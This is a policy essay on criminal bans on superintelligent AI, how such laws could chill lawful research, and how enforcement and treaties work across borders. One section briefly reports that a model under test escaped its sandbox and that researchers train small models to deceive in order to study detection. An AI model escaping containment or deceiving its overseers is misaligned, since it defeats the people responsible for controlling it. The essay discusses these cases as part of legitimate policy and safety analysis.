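Legislators who propose a ban can cite polls in their favour. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 63% of American voters said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60% of British adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Both sponsors campaign for stricter rules, but other surveys had similar results.

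Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, reported that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing. Only 5% wanted fast development with little regulation.

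Polls on a pause in AI development show the effect more directly. In spring 2023 YouGov found between 58% and 61% in favour, depending on how it framed the question. The research group Rethink Priorities then asked its own version and found 51% in favour and 25% against. In 2025 Gallup asked a milder question and found that 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed.

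None of these questions mentioned life sentences for researchers or that a ban might cover models people already use. Someone who opposes superintelligence in a survey might object if the law took away their coding assistant. A poll that described the actual bills, including their penalties and the products they might remove, would be a better guide to whether the public would accept enforcement.

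## Whom do these laws deter besides their targets?

A law against dangerous AI can stop work that nobody meant to forbid. A tester who removes a model's safeguards to measure how well it hacks does much the same thing as a criminal who wants a hacking tool. If the law allows the test but the tester gives it up for fear of prosecution, the law has had a chilling effect.

### Why people give up lawful work

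Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) is still the leading account of how laws deter people other than their targets. Statutes are often vague, courts make mistakes, and a defence costs money even if it succeeds, so even people who are sure their conduct is lawful have to consider that a court might disagree. Schauer calls deterrence benign when it prevents what the law forbids, and uses "chilling" only when it prevents protected activity.

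Suppose a researcher values a lawful test of an AI model at $20,000, mostly as a step in her career. She thinks there is a 1% chance that prosecutors will charge her. Her defence would then cost $300,000, and there would be a one-in-ten chance that a court wrongly convicted her. She would give up $5 million to avoid the sentence. Her expected cost is

0.01 × ($300,000 + 0.1 × $5 million) = $8,000

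so she runs the test. If the legislature lengthens the sentence until she would give up $30 million to avoid it, her expected cost rises to $33,000 and she drops the test, which is as lawful as it was before. Vaguer wording can do the same by making a charge more likely. At a 3% chance, even the shorter sentence gives an expected cost of $24,000.

A test may be worth millions to the public, but a researcher deciding whether to run it doesn't take that into account. Canes-Wrone and Dorf (2015) make the same point about speakers in *Measuring the Chilling Effect*. Speakers are easy to deter because they bear all of the legal risk and get only part of the benefit.

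Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, considers the deterrence theory too narrow and poorly supported by evidence. Penney argues that people mostly conform to what they think others find acceptable, and that legal uncertainty makes them conform more. If so, a nervous university or funder could stop a project even when prosecution is very unlikely.

Chilling effects are hard to measure because researchers have to count things that did not happen. People also drop projects for several reasons at once and may not know which one was decisive. American courts have not settled how much evidence of a chilling effect they need. According to the law review article *Chill*, the Supreme Court has struck down some laws because they might chill speech and dismissed similar complaints about others, without stating a test.

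Canes-Wrone and Dorf measured the effect by comparing abortion rates across US states over more than two decades, looking at states that banned late abortions. In those states, lawful abortions fell in the month before the cut-off. If doctors had followed the letter of the laws, the number should have stayed level or risen, as some women came earlier. The result held after the study controlled for public opinion and the number of providers, though it is still a correlation. Canes-Wrone and Dorf chose abortion partly because nobody had collected comparable data on speech, and nobody has collected it on AI research either.

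### Pathogen research after 2001

Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after Congress passed its 2001 and 2002 laws on possessing dangerous pathogens. They compared these with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium the laws did not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for papers published per $1 million of US research funding.

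| Organism | Before the laws | After the laws | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the laws can't account for the whole increase. Dividing by 1.5 to adjust for this leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures may overstate the laws' effect, and Morse doubts that the laws alone explain the increase. Funding for work on these pathogens rose steeply after 2001, and money spent on new laboratories or vaccine development produces few papers at first.

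But the laws clearly caused some of the added delay and expense. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that clearance to enter a top-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By the time of the study, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even a lower-security laboratory for training. Others complained of paperwork and of research money spent on guards and cameras.

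These are burdens of obeying the law, which differ from a chilling effect. The number of papers and authors grew, and CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports no mass exodus of scientists and no sign that a few institutions had come to control access to the work. But authors left pathogen research at a higher rate than before, which was not true of *Klebsiella* research. American scientists also published less with foreign colleagues on anthrax projects that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. That decline is the closest to a chilling effect, because the possession rules were aimed at the dangerous bacteria, which those projects did not use.

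Individual cases may have added to the caution. Tomas Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut, kept some anthrax-infected tissue when his professor asked him to clear out a freezer. Prosecutors charged him in 2002 with unjustified possession. In Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, a dean said that students are trained to keep such specimens.

### Scientists with ties to China

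The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage. In universities, it mostly pursued scientists of Chinese origin for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions on federal grant applications. By 2022 the government had openly investigated about 150 academics and charged about two dozen. One was Gang Chen, an MIT engineer whose laboratory closed after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all charges against him a year later.

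Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. Asked why, 84% of this group said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Presumably few of them were hiding anything from the government, but they had seen that a paperwork error could lead to an arrest.

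The survey did not use a random sample. It went out on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's case, and frightened scientists had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues say that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. Scientists who think about leaving also may not go, since leaving is much harder.

Their second source was the institutions listed on 2.3 million papers, which show when an author moves. By 2018 about four to five times as many junior scientists were returning to China each year as in 2005–2010, and by 2021 five to six times as many in most fields. The rise began long before the China Initiative, and China was offering scientists good posts and money throughout, so the data show at most a modest acceleration. Only a small share of Chinese-born scientists in the United States left.

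A later study, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, has a better comparison group. It covers investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research, and compares scientists who had worked with partners in China with those who had worked with partners in other countries. The output of the first group fell relative to that of the second. General trends such as the pandemic are therefore less likely to explain the fall, although travel to China was unusually difficult in those years.

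### Security researchers

Like the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 can deter people who look for flaws in software. It forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, and lets copyright owners sue. Under threat of such a suit, a group of Princeton researchers withdrew a paper that a conference had already accepted.

In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) had four researchers ask 75 companies for permission to test a product. Excluding unclear cases, companies agreed to 13 of 33 requests from academics but only two of 20 from independent researchers. A company that ignores an email may just be busy, so silence is weak evidence of a legal threat. Two other researchers had agreed to help with the study but pulled out because they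 feared retaliation from companies.

The team then surveyed more than 100 security researchers, and almost a quarter reported legal threats or legal action over their work. The team found respondents through the archives of security mailing lists, so the survey probably missed people whom the law had already driven out of the field.

The most detailed recent evidence is in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, for which Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 British and American researchers about 130 projects and incidents, as well as eight lawyers and other professionals who support researchers. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) summarizes the results and describes people who abandoned projects or avoided whole topics. Some didn't report the flaws they had found, which left the flaws unrepaired and made the researchers a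 target for thieves. A stranger offered one of them a large sum for such a collection. Because the study sought out people who had faced legal risk, it can't show how common these reactions are.

The researchers named contract law as a risk far more often than any criminal statute, because companies' terms of service often forbid independent testing. They named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act second most often and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act third.

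Some governments have responded with exemptions. The DMCA bans breaking digital locks, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time. The Librarian exempted good-faith security research in 2015 and has since renewed and widened the exemption. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for such research. Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal have added legal protections, according to *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*. Germany has not, and *Research Threats* lists a programmer there who was fined €3,000 after finding a security flaw while working for a customer.

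The American exemptions have helped less than they might. Neither prevents a company from suing for breach of contract, and the Justice Department can withdraw its policy at any time. Pisaniello and colleagues report that researchers doubted whether such informal improvements would last.

### When lawsuits drive out useful products

Civil liability can have the same effect on manufacturers. Between 1978 and 1981 American families filed nine suits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, mostly over brain damage that later research largely failed to link to the vaccine. Two of the three US manufacturers stopped selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Supplies ran so short that in December 1984 federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster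 doses.

Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation scheme, funded by a tax on each dose. Families must apply to the scheme before they can sue. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or, for listed injuries that appear within a set time, that the vaccine was the cause. The scheme has paid out more than $5 billion. In return, the law limits suits against manufacturers, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that it bars all claims over a vaccine's design.

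Three companies are too few for statistical analysis, and vaccines were a low-profit business anyway. But the timing and Lederle's own estimate strongly suggest that lawsuits can drive out a product that does far more good than harm. The example is a less certain guide to AI. Congress could safely shield vaccine makers because the Food and Drug Administration has to approve each vaccine before anyone sells it, and no statute requires an agency to do that for AI models.

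The evidence on small aircraft is weaker. American makers shipped about 17,800 in 1978 and 928 in 1994. The industry blamed the decline on lawsuits, many of them over planes that were decades old. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against the makers of small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, started again, and the industry's shipments rose to about 2,800 in 2000.

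That was still only a sixth of the 1978 figure. If lawsuits had been the main cause of the collapse, the recovery should have been larger, although the law left makers liable for newer planes. Fuel prices, recessions and a huge stock of used planes also reduced sales, which recovered during an economic boom.

The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that a plane became less likely to crash once the 18-year limit ended its maker's liability, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could not count on damages. The same might not happen with AI, since a user has much less control over a model than a pilot has over a plane.

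### Export rules in the laboratory

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to improve the flight of drones. He let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, see restricted data, and took some of it on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year sentence. The appeals court held in 2011 that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the government's list of controlled military technology.

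Roth bore some blame, because his university's export control officer had warned him. Still, professors learned from the case that they could go to prison for letting their own students do research.

Most academics don't run this risk, because fundamental research is exempt. A 1985 presidential directive defined this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The EAR do not apply to technology arising from such research if the researchers intend to publish it. The exemption does not apply when a sponsor can forbid publication, which is why Roth could not rely on it.

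An exemption for published research would protect an AI professor who publishes everything, but it would not clearly protect an outside tester who signs a confidentiality agreement to examine an unreleased model, even though the tester may be doing more for safety. Under rules like the June order that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff, a lab would have a reason to hire only American testers.

The dispute over intrusion software shows how an export rule that describes a tool by its function can affect people other than its targets. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to restrict the kind of spyware that companies were selling to repressive governments. The controls covered software for creating and running "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. Security researchers also write code that breaks into computers,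 to prove that a flaw is real.

When BIS proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Under the proposal, an American might have needed a licence to send a German company a working demonstration of a flaw in its product. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with the controls. BIS dropped its proposal, and in December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted exchanges about software flaws and responses to cyberattacks.

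Most of this evidence comes from predictions by people who opposed the rule. The EU had applied the 2013 wording since the end of 2014, and European security research continued, although nobody measured how much the wording hindered it. Still, experts could spot the problem as soon as they read the draft, and repairing the international text took four years.

### Would an AI ban stop safety research?

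AI safety researchers often have to produce the behaviour they want to prevent. Some use elicitation, which means giving a model better tools and instructions, or training it further, to learn the most it can do. Others train small models to deceive in order to test ways of catching deception.

Both bills could cover this work. Eliciting better hacking from a model arguably counts as a "material improvement" under ControlAI's draft, even if the tester means well. Under the US bill, a university that trained a model to deceive would possess a system with a banned trait. The fault requirement adds to the problem, because a laboratory that never tested for the trait might be able to claim that it didn't know, but one that has measured it can't.

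A supporter of a ban could reply that some of this research should stop. A technique that gets a model to hack better in a test would also help a criminal, and a model being tested can escape its sandbox, as happened in July. In Schauer's terms, deterring such work would be benign if the legislature meant to forbid it. But that argument doesn't apply to training small models to lie in a university laboratory, because those models endanger nobody.

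There is little evidence from AI researchers themselves, and most of it concerns companies' terms of service. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that these terms often prohibit safety research, so people who test a model without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) examined AI companies' terms as of November 2025 and found that they still left independent researchers poorly protected. It includes no interviews with affected researchers, so it shows the legal risk but not how many people gave up a project because of it.

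This fits what Park and Thomas heard from computer scientists, who worried most about contracts. So the main legal threat to outside testers today probably comes from AI companies. A criminal ban would add the threat of prison, including for researchers inside the companies, whom the terms of service don't affect.

Incident reports raise a similar problem, because a lab's own account of an escape can become evidence against it. Thomas Butler's report of missing plague vials led to his prosecution, mostly on other charges. A lab's lawyers could reasonably cite his case when advising it not to call the authorities.

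Aviation has partly solved the problem of penalties discouraging people from reporting mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The system has collected more than two million reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Anonymity would be much harder for AI, because there are few frontier developers and the details of an incident would often identify the company. An AI scheme would therefore have to rely on legal protection, like the self-reporting scheme in ControlAI's draft.

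### Exemptions, safe harbours and advance rulings

A research exemption removes some research from the law's scope, but it is difficult to decide who qualifies. An exemption for universities would leave out independent researchers, who already have the most trouble getting permission from companies. An exemption for anyone whose purpose is safety would be easy to abuse, since every frontier developer says it works on safety.

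The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by limiting quantity. A laboratory may make small amounts of even the most dangerous listed chemicals for research or medicine, and does not have to declare them if the total is under 100 grams a year. An AI law could similarly exempt experiments below a set amount of computing power, which would protect a university that trains a small model to deceive. Testers who need to examine the largest models would still need separate permission to test models that somebody else has built.

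A **safe harbour** is a promise not to penalise people who follow certain rules, though the law stays in place. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates asked AI companies for one to protect good-faith testers from bans and lawsuits. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that it would also bring a wider range of people into safety testing, which now depends heavily on who does it.

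However, companies and prosecutors aren't bound by each other's promises or policies. Researchers asked for an exemption from the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks so they could test AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress refused in 2024, partly because the main obstacle was the companies' terms rather than that ban. To remove testers' fear, a legislature would have to protect them from prosecution, breach-of-contract claims and account bans in the same statute.

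Clear thresholds help people whose work falls far below them. Most academics would be safe under a ban that applied only above the US bill's limit of 10^25 operations, but small models can also have the traits that the bill bans.

A government can offer advance rulings for borderline cases. A company worried about breaking the US law against bribing foreign officials can describe a planned deal to the Justice Department, which must answer within 30 days of receiving complete information. A favourable answer creates a presumption that the deal is lawful. Yet the department has issued fewer than 100 opinions since 1980, probably because companies don't want to draw attention to a doubtful deal or wait for an answer.

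AI researchers would have the same worries, and an official who fears blame for an accident has strong reason to refuse permission or not reply. An AI agency could reduce the problem by publishing its rulings without names, so that many laboratories could use the same answer. The statute could also allow small, contained experiments to go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days.

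## What can national law do about work done abroad?

A lab that dislikes a ban, or can't find out what it allows, may move its work to another country. Criminal bans, civil liability and export controls can all apply abroad to some extent, but a government usually needs other governments' help to enforce them there.

### Crimes committed in another country

Every country claims the power to punish crimes on its own territory. Many also punish their citizens for some acts abroad, and foreigners whose acts abroad cause damage inside the country. Aleksey Ivanov, a Russian, broke into American companies' computers from Russia. In 2000 the FBI lured him to Seattle with a fake job interview and arrested him. A federal judge held that US law applied because the damage occurred in Connecticut.

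The same reasoning would cover a foreign lab whose agents attacked American servers. It would be much harder to apply to a foreign training run that has not yet hurt anyone, so a ban on development has to rely mainly on territory or citizenship.

ControlAI's draft bases jurisdiction only on where the work is done, so a British engineer who moved to Dubai and built a superintelligent system entirely there would commit no offence. If she made nerve gas there instead, Britain could prosecute her when she came home, because the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies to British nationals and companies anywhere. Section 175, the American biological weapons offence, also covers acts by US nationals abroad. Parliament could add a similar clause to a ban on superintelligence.

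A clause that extends a criminal ban to work done abroad can deter lawful collaboration. Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 made it a crime to import or use human embryonic stem cells without a permit. German scientists feared prosecution for joining foreign projects that were legal where they took place, and in 2008 the German parliament limited the offence to work in Germany.

A government also has to get custody of the suspect. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Under the treaty between Britain and the United States, it must also be punishable by a year or more in prison in both. An American executive in California who directed forbidden work in London could be guilty under ControlAI's draft, but the United States would probably not have to extradite the executive unless it had a similar ban.

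In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread from Manila to millions of computers. Police identified a suspect, Onel de Guzman, but the Philippines had no law against releasing such a program. Prosecutors dropped the case, and he could not be extradited because the alleged act was not a crime in the Philippines. Filipino legislators passed such a law within weeks, but it did not apply to past acts.

When another country has not banned the same conduct, prosecutors can sometimes still seek extradition by charging a more general crime. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States. Canada did not share the American sanctions on Iran that led to the case, but Meng was charged with misleading a bank, and a Canadian judge ruled that this would be fraud in Canada too. She went home in 2021 after a deal with American prosecutors. A developer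 who lied to a cloud provider about a banned training run might face a similar charge. Even then, some countries, including China, refuse to extradite their own citizens.

### Foreign judgments and export licences

A plaintiff who wins a lawsuit may be unable to collect if the defendant keeps its money in a country whose courts won't enforce the judgment. In 2011 a court in Ecuador ordered the oil company Chevron to pay for pollution, and the award eventually came to about $9.5 billion. Chevron had no assets in Ecuador. An American judge found that the plaintiffs' lawyer had obtained the judgment by fraud and barred them from profiting from it in the United States. Canadian courts refused to let the plaintiffs collect from Chevron's Canadian subsidiary.

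Courts are especially reluctant to enforce foreign punitive damages. In the 1990s, the highest courts of Germany and Japan refused to enforce the punitive part of Californian judgments. This is another problem for Weil's plan to make developers pay for near misses. In the earlier drug trial example, a developer with all its assets in Germany might have to pay the $10 million in ordinary damages but not the $20 billion in punitive damages.

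Foreign victims can instead sue where the developer is based, as the Lebanese family did when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco. American judges can decline such cases if another country's courts seem more suitable. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, a New York judge sent the victims' claims to India, where the company settled for $470 million.

Export controls are the only one of the three tools designed mainly to work abroad. They can even restrict a person's work. In October 2022, the US began requiring its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China. Within days, the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. BIS could try to write a similar rule for Americans who work at foreign AI labs, although it would need authority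 from Congress that clearly covers AI research.

A domestic ban and an export control can each cover what the other misses. The export control does not restrict training in the United States, while a ban limited to American territory would let a lab send its weights to a foreign server and continue training there. If sending the weights also required a licence, a lab without one would have to start training again abroad.

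### Where stem-cell research went

The best evidence on whether research moves abroad comes from a limit on funding. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money for newer ones.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) tracked papers that cited 16 founding articles in stem cell research. The comparison field was RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, which was equally new and exciting but unaffected by the policy. American output fell 35–40% below the expected level. The shortfall was 59% in 2002–03 and 29% in 2004–07, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

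Elite universities recovered almost completely, probably because they could attract private money. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not after that. The decline began before the policy could have affected many published papers. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about what the new president would do may have discouraged researchers, which would make part of the decline a chilling effect.

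Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant loss over the decade. Americans contributed 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 29% of other stem-cell papers. This is compatible with an early loss, because a few bad years when the field was small hardly affect a total that runs to 2010.

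But the work moved. Within the United States, it became concentrated in states that funded it themselves, above all California. American scientists also worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive countries, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields studied.

Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, as restrictive, and most of them made at least some research on human embryonic stem cells illegal. These countries produced only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of other stem-cell papers. Public disapproval may explain part of the difference. Still, it appears that a government can keep much of a forbidden field out of its own laboratories, and that other countries then do more of it. A national ban may therefore be enough for a government that objects to the use of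 embryos at home, but not for one that fears what the research could produce anywhere.

People can sometimes avoid a national ban by moving only the banned step abroad. In 2016 a team led by John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people. The method replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. US law effectively prevented doctors from using it to start a pregnancy, so Zhang's team created the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico, where Zhang said there were "no rules". An AI company could likewise keep its staff in San Francisco and run only the banned training abroad, unless the ban also covered people who directed the run from home.

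### Can a training run move as easily?

Researchers and model weights can leave a country within a day, but a company can't move its largest training runs abroad that quickly, because the chips need hundreds of megawatts of electricity and elaborate cooling. It could rent an existing data centre abroad, as Chinese companies have done in Malaysia, but few sites are large enough and other customers may already be using them.

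Governments can also detect the largest data centres. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that a data centre with computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide. They think intelligence services could probably find one equal to 10,000 chips, but are unsure whether they could find one equal to 1,000.

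That uncertainty matters for the US superintelligence bill. By their figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to complete 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would reach the bill's limit of 10^25 operations in about four months. A developer could therefore move a run of that size to a site that foreign governments might never notice. A run 100 times larger would need 100,000 H100s for the same four months and be much harder to move or hide.

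### How treaties spread national crimes

A treaty can remove safe havens by requiring every member to pass similar criminal laws, which also makes extradition easier. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires each country to prohibit and prevent the development of such weapons on its territory. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, calls for "appropriate penal legislation". CBW Events describes a treaty without such steps as "essentially just a declaration of intent".

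Many countries have been slow to pass the laws needed to carry out the chemical weapons treaty. According to the annual count by the organisation that oversees the treaty, OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 member countries had reported passing a law by July 2025, but only 130 had covered all the basic measures. These measures include penalties and, unlike ControlAI's draft, criminal laws that apply abroad. The 27 countries not among the 166 had no law or had not reported one, and only nine of them answered that year's questionnaire.

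Four years earlier, OPCW (2021) had counted 118 countries with complete laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The number had since risen by three a year, and at that rate the remaining 63 countries would need another 21 years. The figures rely on governments' own reports, and a law does not guarantee compliance. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks.

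Legal gaps in countries without large data centres might not matter much at first. They would matter more if developers learned to train dangerous models on a few hundred chips, or if someone took stolen weights to a country where using them was legal.

### A treaty against superintelligence

ControlAI's draft would require British ministers to hold international meetings at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament on their efforts to get a worldwide ban. Sobel wants Britain to raise AI safety when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

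Others have drafted the treaty itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues wrote a more detailed proposal at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Their treaty would combine national offences with controls on chips and international inspections, under a council initially made up of the United States and China.

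The treaty would require member countries to forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the US bill's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent.

The draft would also require each country to punish forbidden research, including work on more efficient training methods, but it leaves the sentences to national legislatures. The ban covers funding, teaching and hosting the research as well as doing it, so that a company could not evade it by hiring an engineer in a second country to operate chips in a third.

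The ban on research is the most intrusive part of the plan, but the limits on computing would soon fail without it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, too few for the treaty to require any monitoring.

Within 120 days, governments would have to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility, though private owners could keep the chips. Members could normally trade AI chips with one another, but exports to non-members would face a presumption of denial. Countries that couldn't make enough good chips themselves would therefore have a reason to join.

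Inspections are a weak point of the MIRI draft. A member would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the whole council agreed, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection requested by another member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. But no country requested one in the treaty's first 28 years, so stronger powers might not lead to more inspections. The MIRI draft relies more on each country's spies and on whistleblowers, whom members would offer asylum. If a country kept breaking the rules, others could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt its project by other means.

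Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, that it would mean giving up useful AI, and that authoritarian governments could abuse the monitoring. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

### Does a ban hand the lead to someone else?

Until there is a treaty, opponents can argue that banning superintelligence in one country only lets a less careful country build it first. In a House of Lords debate in January (Hansard, 2026), the Conservative peer Lord Markham said he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than about the West doing so. He argued that nuclear weapons spread even though they need huge, visible plants, and that superintelligence would be easier to hide. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, called a moratorium unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one desirable but expected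 President Trump's administration to obstruct it.

Markham's examples are weak for now, because neither North Korea nor any terrorist group is known to have anything like the chips that frontier training requires. China is a more serious rival. Scher and colleagues, who support a worldwide ban, estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years.

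These estimates concern the time needed to reach the current American frontier, not to build superintelligence. Chinese labs also learn from American models and published methods, so they might slow down once they had nothing ahead of them to copy. Chip controls could lengthen the delay, although Chinese chips are improving. Most frontier developers work outside Britain, so a British ban would gain much less time but also give up less of a lead.

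How much the lead matters depends on whether anyone could control superintelligence. If its builders could, the first country to have it might dominate the others, and stopping alone would be a serious risk. If nobody could, being first would bring no advantage, and even a few months' delay might help safety research. In the Lords debate, Lord Hunt, who had called for an international moratorium, argued that no country has an interest in losing control of its infrastructure or armed forces. That gives rivals a common interest, but only if their leaders believe the danger is real.

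Supporters of a treaty pointed out that rivals have reached such agreements before. Lord Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and said every country signed it within two years, though universal membership took until 2009. The protocol is still an encouraging precedent, partly because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, much as the MIRI draft would restrict chips. But manufacturers had substitutes for the banned chemicals, while AI developers have no obvious substitute for more capable models.

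A legislature that doesn't want its country to stop dangerous AI development alone could pass a ban that takes effect only when named rival countries adopt one too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause on similar terms. The risk is that every country waits for the others to act. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, had not done so nearly 30 years later. Testing mostly stopped anyway, and North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2025.
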